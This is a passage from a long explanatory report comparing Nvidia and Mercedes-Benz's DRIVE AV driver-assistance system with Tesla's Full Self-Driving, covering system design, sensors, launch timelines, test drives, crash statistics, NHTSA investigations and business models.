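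These descriptions are compatible if the evaluator uses the conventional system's view of the road to test each path the network proposes. Suppose a branch partly covers a stop sign, and the network proposes to roll through the junction at 15 km/h. The conventional system has detected the sign, and its rules require a full stop. The evaluator rejects the network's path, so the car follows the conventional plan and stops at the line. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, or what it does if both plans look bad.

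He argued for the design by saying that nobody can know a trained network is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". Engineers cannot list all of a network's possible mistakes in advance, but they can read and test a rule, such as one about stop signs. A second system also makes a dangerous failure less likely, because both systems would have to fail at once.

As an invented example, if the network proposed a dangerous path in one of every 1,000 scenes and the check missed one in 100 of those, a dangerous path would get through once in 100,000 scenes. That assumes the two systems fail independently, but low sun that blinds a camera could mislead both. If such shared failures made the check miss one dangerous path in five, one would get through every 5,000 scenes. The benefit therefore depends on how much the two systems' weaknesses differ, which Nvidia does not quantify in its descriptions.

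The check can also reject good paths. If it wrongly rejects one good path in 200, then in 1,000 scenes it would stop the one dangerous path and about five good ones. Each of those five might feel to the driver like pointless braking or hesitation. Engineers can loosen the check to get a smoother ride, but it will then miss more dangerous paths.

A harder problem is that the evaluator switches to the conventional fallback system when the network's output is uncertain, which will often be in the rare situations that conventional software handles worst. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a fixed rule will keep the car at the line. That is safe enough, and a supervising driver can press the accelerator, but an empty robotaxi would block the junction. The design is therefore better suited to Level 2 cars than to the driverless cars that Nvidia also wants to equip.

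Building two systems is also expensive. Huang said the conventional one had taken six or seven years and that several thousand people work on self-driving at Nvidia. Hogan pointed out that Tesla once used a similar mixture and that FSD improved rapidly after Tesla dropped it. He still thought Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz had chosen the right way to start, but expected it to take years to find out whether their system can keep up with purely end-to-end ones.

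Huang also told the audience that every line of the car's code was safety certified, but the certificates Nvidia listed in its post on the award cover less than that. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified Nvidia's cybersecurity process. TÜV Rheinland, also German, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Nvidia also wrote that its car operating system meets the strictest level of an industry safety standard. These are useful evidence of careful engineering, but they don't measure how often the network chooses a good path.

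### The sensors and the computer

Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* page, updated in November 2026, lists 27 sensors: 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances. The computer that processes their data performs up to 254 trillion operations a second. According to heise online, two of the CLA's cameras face forward, one with a wide view and one with a telephoto lens. Four others cover the car's surroundings, and another four detect cross traffic and vehicles in the blind spots.

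The CLA has no lidar, which heise online describes as expensive. Dickmann (2026), a consultant and former Mercedes-Benz engineer, argued that a Level 2 system doesn't need lidar if its cameras and radars are good enough. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while the CLA also has radars. Mercedes-Benz told Hogan that these should help in heavy fog and at night.

Some reports in January gave higher figures, about 30 sensors and 508 trillion operations a second, but Mercedes-Benz does not seem to have removed anything since. George's *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving. It Handles City Streets*, published on the day of the keynote, listed the same 27 sensors, so "about 30" was probably rounded. The lower computing figure also predates November, since heise online gave it almost a year before the launch.

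Huang said that the car had "dual Orins", and Hogan gives 254 as the output of a single chip. The 508 in the January reports is twice that, so it presumably covers two chips, while Mercedes-Benz's 254 covers one. The company does not specify on its page whether the production car has only one Orin or also has a second as a backup that adds no working capacity. This would matter to an owner who hopes for years of updates, because a single chip leaves less room for a larger network.

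### A launch that moved from early 2026 to 2027

Huang said the first "AV car from NVIDIA" would arrive in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, but he may not have meant that it would come with the complete software. Americans got the car, with the necessary sensors, before they could use the software to drive whole routes. Reporters understandably took his statement as a promise about the software. Gizmodo's *Mercedes-Benz Chases After Tesla's FSD With MB.Drive Assist Pro* expected the software in new cars from the spring.

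NVIDIA's January post gave a more cautious date, "by end of this year". In April, Dickmann still expected a US launch in 2026, with sales in Europe from 2027.

By November the date for most American customers had moved to 2027. Mercedes-Benz planned to give selected owners and lessees in California early access from December 2026 and to release the system in the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven's review for the car site Motor1, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Mercedes-Benz's page gives the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany. Langness (2026) writes in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* of being told to expect nationwide availability by the end of 2027, though that date might refer to the full range of models.

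If the California programme starts on time, Nvidia will have kept its written promise only in the narrowest sense, by reaching a group of early users in one state. An ordinary buyer who took Huang's first-quarter date to include the software will have waited about a year longer than expected. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that owners of cars with the right hardware will at least be able to buy the system as a download.

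Several reports treated the launch as if it had already happened. CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Launches Parking Lot to Destination Driver Assist in USA* (2026) did so in January. As late as October, La Rocco wrote in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that Germany would get the system after its start in China and North America, though it had started only in China. La Rocco reported that the German launch would begin in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026, with orders opening in the first half of 2027.

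### China got the system first, with Momenta's software

Mercedes-Benz has offered MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO in China since it introduced the new CLA there. The driving software in those cars comes from Momenta, a Chinese company in which Mercedes-Benz has held a stake since 2017. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz developed the version for Western markets together. Dickmann and heise online both describe this split between China and Western markets, which heise online attributes to the regulatory and political climate.

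Huang's timetable had put Asia last, but it came first. The first customers to use MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO were using Momenta's software rather than DRIVE AV. Mercedes-Benz told Dickmann that it intends the two versions to behave identically, apart from adjustments for local signs, road markings and habits. Even if it succeeds, results on Chinese roads would be evidence about Momenta's software, not Nvidia's.

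Mercedes-Benz has since added a third supplier, Wayve, whose software will assist drivers in a new model. Nvidia is evidently not the carmaker's only partner in automated driving, though the page calls it the "first strategic partner" in that field.

### What happened on the test drives

The evidence on how well DRIVE AV drives comes mostly from journalists' short trips. Mercedes-Benz flew Hogan and Langness to San Francisco for the November drives and paid for Hogan's hotel and meals. The cars may not have been CLAs. Auto Bild's German review, *Was der neue Mercedes-Assistent wirklich kann*, reports using two SUVs, a GLC in the city and a GLS on the highway. Hogan lists the GLC and the CLA as cars that will get the same system.

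Hogan sat in the driver's seat for a 25-minute loop that began in the Financial District and headed towards the Embarcadero waterfront. He thought the car drove about as confidently as the version of FSD he had tried in late 2025, and he praised how it dealt with double-parked trucks. He was unsettled when the car, while waiting to turn left from the outer of two left-turn lanes, began to move into the other one to prepare for a turn several blocks later. The car signalled, and he believed the move was legal.

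Bierenkoven's loop through the city centre took 45 minutes, with a Mercedes-Benz engineer in the passenger seat. He had to take over at a four-way stop with construction work. The car coped without help when a double-parked truck forced it to deal with oncoming traffic and when someone on a hired scooter shot out in front of it at a junction. He thought it drove naturally, but several other journalists told him it was too aggressive at junctions, where it crept up to the lights or accelerated too hard. Engineers told him some of this was deliberate, so that drivers wouldn't feel the car was stuck. Mercedes-Benz is working on gentler and bolder driving modes.

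The other reviews were also favourable on the whole. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* for Jalopnik, judged the system impressive for Level 2++. Stevens (2026), in *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* for Engadget, presented it as another step towards self-driving. Langness was warier, and wrote that parts of his own drive made it wise to keep the human responsible.

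These drives show that the system can handle a busy American city for long stretches, but they can't establish how often it fails. Even if Bierenkoven took over only once, one takeover in 45 minutes is statistically consistent with a true average anywhere from one every eight minutes to one every 30 hours. The company also hosted the drives and supplied the cars, so the reviewers did not experience the range of roads and weather that an owner does in a year.

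George rode as a passenger in an earlier CLA prototype in San Francisco while Lucas Bolster, Mercedes-Benz's manager of automated and assisted driving, supervised. The car turned left across oncoming traffic and gave way to pedestrians, but had slight trouble with a double-parked car. Hogan and Bierenkoven both saw later cars get past double-parked trucks without difficulty. This is encouraging, but a few encounters with parked vehicles are weak evidence of progress.

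The reviewer for heise online counted three situations in 45 minutes that the car did not handle perfectly, none of them dangerous. In one, the car drove rather close to oncoming vehicles that were pulling out to pass a vehicle blocking their lane. A second test car with the same software and sensors changed lanes sometimes sooner and sometimes later than the first, so two reviewers could form different impressions of the same software.

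In April, Dickmann rode as a passenger for an hour around Sindelfingen, near Stuttgart. He was most impressed by the motorway roadworks, where the car followed temporary lanes that might have confused even a human. He noted that the sun was shining, traffic was light and there were few pedestrians, and he thanked the former colleagues at Mercedes-Benz who had arranged the drive.

The only failure rate from Mercedes-Benz is much less flattering. Christoph von Hugo, the company's head of active safety, told heise online that the system had made the correct decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart. At that rate, it would get through ten such situations without a mistake only about 35% of the time, and through 20 about 12% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how the testers chose the situations and what they counted as wrong. Waiting too long behind a parked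 van is a very different mistake from missing a red light. The figure also dates from long before the November drives, so Mercedes-Benz has had time to improve the software.

When a driver has to intervene in a test car, the car records the camera images and sensor data, and people examine what went wrong. Nvidia's programs then simulate many variations of the incident, and engineers use the simulations to improve the driving software. Mercedes-Benz officials told George that owners might get updates about every three months.

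### Hands on the wheel in the city

Unlike Tesla, Mercedes-Benz requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel in city traffic. Bolster told George that Mercedes-Benz saw no good safety case for hands-free driving in cities, because drivers take longer to react once they let go. At 50 km/h, a car travels another seven metres if the driver takes half a second longer to react.

In practice, the car did not enforce the rule strictly. Hogan found that he could often drive for about five minutes without a reminder if the cabin camera detected that he was paying attention and the traffic was manageable. When a reminder did come, a light touch was usually enough to clear it.

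Mercedes-Benz also plans to launch a separate function, Hands-Free Highway Assist, in the United States in 2027. It will let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), and it can change lanes, overtake and take exits.

The hands-on rule fits another feature, which Mercedes-Benz calls cooperative steering. The driver can correct the car's position without switching the system off, whereas turning the wheel disengages many other assistance systems. On a street with parked cars on both sides, Bierenkoven thought the car was driving too near the oncoming lane, so he nudged it towards the parked cars, and it stayed there. Cooperative steering makes supervision more comfortable, but it also makes failures harder to count, because a driver may nudge the car out of preference or to correct a mistake.

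### What the Euro NCAP award measured

Euro NCAP, an independent European organisation that crash-tests new cars, named the CLA its Best Performer of 2025, and both Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have promoted the result. Huang told his audience that it made the CLA "the world's safest car". Mercedes-Benz's *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026) makes a narrower, more accurate claim, because Euro NCAP compared only the 49 models it tested that year.

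The award is based on a weighted total of scores in four areas, according to International Fleet World's *Five safest cars tested by Euro NCAP in 2025 revealed*: protection of adult occupants, protection of child occupants, protection of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, and safety assistance. The last two areas include technology that helps prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping support. Nvidia says that DRIVE AV contributed to the CLA's result, which is plausible for these functions.

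However, only standard equipment counts towards the award, and Gizmodo describes MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO as an option. It was also not on sale in Europe in 2025. Euro NCAP therefore assessed how well the CLA protects people in a crash and whether it brakes or steers in an emergency, but not how it chooses a lane, turns left across traffic or follows a route through a city.

Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y were also among Euro NCAP's best cars of the year. In Autotrade.ie's *Euro NCAP names Best-in-Class cars tested in 2025*, Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, said the competition was close, with Tesla only fractionally behind the CLA.

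## How does Tesla's Full Self-Driving work, and how far has it got?

FSD uses a trained network to drive a Tesla from camera images. In December 2026 it was still a Level 2 system in customers' cars, but Tesla had begun carrying passengers with no human driver in limited areas of several US cities. Tesla's published figures suggest that people supervising FSD crash less often than people driving Teslas themselves, though easier roads and better weather may explain part of the difference. The driverless cars have driven far too few miles to show how their fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

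### Eight cameras and one network

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence that the company prepared to win approval in Europe, describes the system at length. Eight cameras give a view all round the car, and a computer with a Tesla-designed chip interprets the images. Motion sensors and satellite positioning help locate the car. A cabin camera and a torque sensor check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car slows to a stop.

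FSD uses an end-to-end network, which learns to imitate good human driving from recorded clips. According to Tesla, keeping a safe distance, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic signals all emerge from this training. Unlike Nvidia, Tesla no longer runs conventional driving software alongside its network.

A network that learns by imitation needs examples of rare situations as well as common ones, and Tesla's main advantage here is its number of cars. In 2025, North American customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD on cars with Tesla's current computer. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles would have come up about 190 times over that distance, but probably not at all in the 793,000 miles that Tesla's engineers covered in their European tests.

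### How customers' cars supply training data

Tesla can't usefully collect all of that footage, so the cars have to pick out the moments worth sending. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, explained the process with an example at the 2019 investor event where Tesla presented its chip. The network was detecting a car with a bicycle on its rear rack as two separate road users. Engineers requested similar images from the fleet, and people labelled the car and bicycle as one object. Tesla then retrained the network on those images and sent the improved version to customers' cars.

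A Tesla patent application in Karpathy's name describes how a car can find such images. A small program called a trigger classifier uses the main network's intermediate results to score each moment, for example by how likely the scene is to include a bicycle on a rack. The car uploads its sensor data only if the score is high enough. When engineers discover a new weakness, they can send cars a new classifier to look for examples of it. Moments when a driver takes over are also useful because they can show both a mistake and how a human corrected it.

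The loop is a good way to collect examples of rare situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the right behavior from them. In Nvidia's tests, more video made little difference once the training set was large. If the same is true of FSD, Tesla benefits more from being able to select unusual moments than from the billions of miles it advertises.

### What Tesla does not disclose

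Tesla has not released FSD's network, so nobody outside the company can run experiments on it like those the researchers at KAIST ran on Alpamayo, which anyone can download. Tesla also has not published the network's size, the full contents of its training data or how often drivers have to intervene.

It is also unclear how much FSD reasons in anything like language. StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a summary of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, reports that Tesla planned to add reasoning to help with complicated situations such as parking. It was also clear from the call that robotaxis and customers' cars used largely the same software design. Tesla has not published enough since then to show whether FSD now produces written reasons like Alpamayo's, or whether any reasoning it does affects the car's path. There is therefore little evidence for claims that one company's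 system reasons better than the other's.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla's cars used to have radar as well as cameras. The company began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

Musk has long argued that people drive using their eyes, on roads designed for human sight, so a car with good cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to do the same. He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe when they disagree. For example, the software might mistake a radar reflection from a metal sign above a motorway for a stopped lorry, while the cameras show a clear road. If the software follows the radar, the car brakes unnecessarily, and if it follows the cameras, the radar has not helped. Cameras are also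 cheap enough to fit to every car, which gives Tesla a larger fleet for collecting data.

People who favour more sensors reply that cameras fail in ways that radar and lidar do not. A camera has to infer distance from an image, which low sun or thick dust can ruin. Radar measures distance and relative speed directly, and works in darkness and fog. Lidar supplies its own light, so it also works at night. It measures shapes much more finely than radar, though fog and dust can weaken it. Mercedes-Benz chose cameras and radar for the CLA, and Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, uses all three.

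The best evidence on Tesla's choice comes from NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility. The agency identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare or something in the air, such as dust, was impairing its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

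In June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla started work on an update to its system for detecting poor visibility. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. In April 2025 the company said a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the glare problem. When NHTSA wrote its findings in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

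Radar is well suited to detecting a vehicle ahead through dust, so these crashes support the case for it. It is unclear how many of them radar would have prevented, because NHTSA did not compare FSD with a similar system that had radar. If the software can recognise that it can't see properly, a supervised Tesla can hand control to the driver in time. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself. Relying on cameras alone is therefore riskier for Tesla's driverless service than for the system its customers use.

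### From a few cars in Austin to more than 1,300

Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* reported Musk's October 2025 forecasts that Tesla would have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin, Texas, by the end of that year, and would operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas. When Nvidia made its announcements in January 2026, Tesla had only begun driverless testing in Austin.

In April, Tesla launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). In its second-quarter filing, Tesla reported that its ride service, Robotaxi, was live in seven major metropolitan areas. The cars were not necessarily driverless in all seven. On 20 August, almost eight months after the date Musk had given, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully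 autonomously.

Most of the early robotaxis were Model Ys, which customers can also buy. The Cybercab is a two-seater that Tesla designed without a steering wheel or pedals. In January, Musk warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, 2026). Tesla began producing the Cybercab in the second quarter and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

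By 2 December the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari puts the whole fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, citing Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies on public data and volunteer reports. In October, NHTSA had estimated about 1,000. Most of the cars were in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless vehicles less than other states do.

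The 10 million miles in Kothari's headline came from a post in which Tesla did not specify how many of them had a human supervisor. At the end of September, the driverless total was only about 2 million miles (3.2 million km), according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). To reach 10 million by 2 December, it would have had to grow by about 20% a week for nine weeks. That is possible, because Tesla had reported weekly growth of at least 10%. But Tesla may also have included miles from its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had human drivers and had already covered more than a million miles by October 2025.

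Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, at least 20 times Tesla's total. Tesla started later but has grown faster. Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million miles, while Tesla began its service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars. But Waymo was developing the technology when much less of it existed, so Tesla's faster growth is better evidence of how the industry has changed than of which company has the better system.

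On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars by mid-2027 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Electrek). Dow, who is openly sceptical, added that Tesla had given the same answer, "end of next year", every year for a decade when asked about timing. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year".

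Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, points out that this was Musk's personal forecast, separate from Tesla's official guidance. Each country also sets its own rules for driverless cars. In December the Cybercab could still drive only inside geofenced areas, zones that Tesla marks on a digital map. At the same meeting Musk said, "We have to be careful about the expansion."

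His forecasts for 2025 were more accurate about what Tesla would do than about when. Tesla did remove its safety drivers, and it reached seven metropolitan areas by mid-2026. Working everywhere is a far larger step than adding cities one by one, so 99% confidence is hard to justify from that record.

### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla has far more data on FSD with a human supervisor. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of North American driving with FSD, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. This rate is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison.

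In the evidence for Europe, Tesla compares FSD with people driving Teslas themselves, in cars that have safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It separates the results by type of road. These are its North American figures for 2025:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions with FSD, per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 40–69% fewer |
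| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 69% fewer |
| Urban collectors (busier town streets) | 22% | 33% | 50% fewer |
| Local access (residential streets) | 4% | 11% | 40% fewer |

Drivers use FSD more on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so a single average for all roads would make it look safer than it is. Tesla avoids this by comparing crash rates on the same types of road. But it acknowledges that it does not control for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and that the results are associations and do not prove cause.

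An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that on a certain kind of street people crash 0.5 times per million miles in clear weather and 2 times per million miles in rain, and that FSD makes no difference. If owners use FSD only in clear weather but drive half of their manual miles in rain, they will have 0.5 crashes per million miles with FSD and 1.25 without it. FSD would then appear to prevent 60% of crashes. Real drivers don't divide their trips so neatly, so the weather is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate how much it explains.

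Tesla also publishes a more flattering comparison with the average US vehicle. To estimate that average, it uses a federal sample and divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one needed towing. The federal data do not separate highways from other roads as Tesla does, so Tesla splits the average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. Tesla admits that these assumptions could skew the result in either direction.

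The safety researcher Phil Koopman is much harsher. His *New Tesla FSD safety data* criticises the data Tesla published in November 2025 for comparing FSD with the US average. The average US car is more than 12 years old, so almost any new car should have a lower crash rate. On highways, Tesla reported one major collision every 8.9 million miles with FSD, 5.9 times the US average distance of 1.5 million miles. Newer Teslas without FSD had one every 5 million miles, and against those cars the ratio falls to 1.8.

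Koopman also objects to what counts as a crash. Tesla includes a collision if FSD was active in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA requires companies to report crashes if the system was active in the 30 seconds before. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's figure leaves out that crash. The US average includes crashes in which a car was towed but no airbag deployed, whereas Tesla mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. In the worst crashes, the impact can destroy the equipment that would have sent the data.

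He concludes that nothing useful follows from the report. That seems too strong for the later European evidence, which uses newer Teslas as a baseline and separates four types of road. An attentive driver using FSD plausibly crashes no more often than the same driver without it, and perhaps less often. But the figures measure the human and the software together. A driver who brakes for a red light that FSD was about to run may prevent a crash that would otherwise have counted, so the figures can't show how the car would do alone.

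### NHTSA's investigations and the crash reports

In March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of FSD's crashes in poor visibility from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. It takes this step when a concern holds up, and can seek a recall afterwards. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and adds six more recent incidents to the original nine. NHTSA wrote that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of such crashes, which is another reason for caution about the company's statistics.

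In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most concern red lights or driving into the wrong lane. In six cases, a Tesla with FSD active entered a junction against a red light and crashed into other vehicles. In at least some of the reported incidents, the car had come to a complete stop before entering the junction.

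NHTSA is examining whether drivers get enough warning to prevent the car from setting off again while the light is still red, because a driver who has seen it stop properly has little reason to expect this. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there, but that doesn't show that the car will handle similar junctions elsewhere.

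Counts of fatal crashes involving Autopilot or FSD are hard to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more fatal US crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly active. The federal records are redacted, so the public can't learn much about what happened. A system can also be switched on without being responsible for the crash. *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (Law360) reports that, in a fatal crash in Texas, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

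NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi on the day it entered service. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the audit covers how Tesla did this for the Cybercab, including whether it treated some standards as not applying to a car without pedals, a steering wheel or mirrors. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information and later extended the deadline to 30 October, as 苏 reported.

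In October NHTSA also began considering a petition about robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. If the allegation is correct, the speeding matters more in a Cybercab than in a customer's Model Y, where the driver can brake.

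### Why 10 million miles are too few

Even if all of Tesla's 10 million robotaxi miles had been driverless and nobody had died, that would show very little about the risk of death. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event has not happened in N miles, one can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below 3/N per mile.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of covering N miles without any is e^(−rN), where e is about 2.718. The highest rate that is still believable at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

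- e^(−rN) = 0.05
- rN = ln(20) ≈ 3
- r ≈ 3/N

For 10 million miles, the limit is three deaths per 10 million miles, or one per 3.3 million. US traffic has roughly one death per 80 million miles. So driving 10 million miles without a death would be compatible with a fatality rate up to 24 times that of US traffic. A fleet ten times as deadly as ordinary traffic would have a 29% chance of covering that distance without a death.

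Tesla would need 240 million driverless miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its death rate was below one per 80 million miles. Even Waymo's 200 million would not be enough. One death would raise the requirement to about 380 million. Tesla also keeps changing the software, and miles from an old version are only partial evidence about a new one.

The rule requires fewer miles for more common events. Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles for supervised FSD, and it could show that robotaxis have them less often if they drove about 16 million miles without one. A real fleet will have some collisions, but researchers can compare their rate with that of human drivers on the same streets long before there are enough miles to compare deaths.

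Owners had driven 8.2 billion miles with supervised FSD by February 2026. At the average US rate, that distance would have included about 100 deaths. The expected number would be lower for fairly new cars driven mostly on highways, but it should still be large enough for a useful comparison. Koopman pointed out that Tesla does not publish the number of deaths, so outsiders can't make that comparison from its reports.

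### Approval in Europe and a new name

In Europe, a United Nations regulation for driver-assistance systems, R171, limits what such a system can do and when. Tesla argued in its evidence that a network like FSD's, which learns from human driving, can't comply with rules designed for predictable, hand-written software. It applied for approval under Article 39 of the European Union's vehicle-approval law, which allows exceptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe.

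Tesla asked for five exemptions. The first two would let FSD start manoeuvres itself and not ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel as long as the cabin camera could monitor them. Mercedes-Benz still wants a hand on the wheel in cities. The other three would let FSD take some bends faster than the regulation allows, start manoeuvres even if the driver has recently been warned about inattention, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

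Tesla reported that its engineers had driven 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. By the rule of three, this shows only that such collisions happen less often than about once every 264,000 miles when trained engineers are supervising. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of single situations in six cities and had no safety-critical events. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77. A driver would probably notice if the car mishandled one roundabout in 90, though a failed test is not necessarily dangerous.

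The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026. By the end of September, it was available in nine EU countries, most recently Croatia, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and had more than 100,000 users there. According to the car site zecar, Tesla reported 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving over the first four months in the five countries that had approved it by then. Owners choose when to switch the system on, which weakens this comparison as it does the American one.

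Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called TAD in Europe, where customers still have to supervise the car at all times. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, uses the new name in a report on the December shareholder meeting and adds that France intends to vote for approval across the EU.

### The older computer in four million cars

The statistics in Tesla's European evidence cover only cars with its current computer, which it calls Hardware 4 or AI4. They don't measure how safe FSD is on the previous computer, HW3, which Tesla introduced in 2019 and fitted until about 2023. Tesla has delivered a little over 10 million cars, and around 4 million of them have HW3.

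In April 2026 Musk admitted that HW3 would never run unsupervised FSD. On 3 December he gave shareholders a new reason. HW3 has only about one-eighth of AI4's effective memory bandwidth (the speed at which data move between memory and processor), although Tesla had designed it to have about a third. He blamed a component that another company had designed for the chip's internal network controller, and likened the problem to a hardware defect. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) reports that he did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the fault.

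Bandwidth matters because the computer has to read the network's parameters from memory repeatedly as new images arrive. In 2019 Tesla gave HW3's bandwidth as 68 gigabytes per second, and AI4 has 224. If HW3 has only one-eighth of AI4's bandwidth, it has 28 gigabytes per second, about 40% of what Tesla stated. A computer that had to read every parameter 20 times a second could then run a network of at most 1.4 gigabytes on HW3, compared with 3.4 at the bandwidth Tesla stated and 11.2 on AI4. These limits are not exact, because chips can keep some data close to the processor, but a network that suits AI4 may still have to shrink a great deal to fit HW3.

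The fault may not be the whole explanation, because Tesla previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected. Even without the fault, HW3 would have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, and Musk did not show that this would have been enough for unsupervised driving.

Owners of these cars will get a reduced version, FSD v14 Lite, which they have to supervise. Tesla had announced a hardware upgrade in April, but Schock considers that plan practically abandoned after the meeting. In October, Tesla did not answer a popular shareholder question about upgrades on its earnings call, as Lambert (2026) noted in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Musk now says that people who bought FSD for an HW3 car will be able to transfer it to a new Tesla or get a discount, though he has not given the terms. Either offer helps only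 owners willing to buy another Tesla. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) predicts lawsuits.

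## How does selling self-driving technology to carmakers differ from building the whole car?

Nvidia sells carmakers the computers and software for self-driving, and the carmakers build the car, sell it and deal with its owner. Tesla does all of this itself, although it trains its software on Nvidia's chips. For an American driver, the two companies' supervised systems would cost about the same over three years. The business models differ more in who can change supplier, who keeps the driving data and who loses money if the technology falls short.

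### Who supplies each layer and who pays

Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2025) describes the company's self-driving products as three computers: DGX, which trains models in a data centre; Omniverse with Cosmos, which simulates driving; and AGX, which goes in the car. A carmaker can buy one without the others, and can add DRIVE AV if it doesn't want to write its own driving software. For Level 4 cars, Nvidia also offers Hyperion 10, a reference design that specifies the computer and sensors to fit.

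The table compares a carmaker that uses Nvidia's technology, such as Mercedes-Benz, with Tesla.

| Layer | Carmaker using Nvidia: supplier and payer | Who can change supplier | Tesla: supplier and payer | Who can change supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computers | Nvidia; carmakers that train their own models pay | Carmaker | Nvidia; Tesla pays | Tesla |
| Simulation | Nvidia; AlpaSim is free, but the computing is not | Carmaker | Tesla, for its own use | Tesla |
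| Driving model | Nvidia; the carmaker pays for DRIVE AV, while Alpamayo is free | Carmaker, usually between car models | Tesla; the driver pays | Tesla |
| In-car chip | Nvidia; the carmaker pays | Carmaker, between car models | Tesla designs it and pays Samsung to manufacture it | Tesla, between chip generations |
| Sensors | Specialist firms; the carmaker pays | Carmaker | Outside firms; Tesla pays | Tesla |
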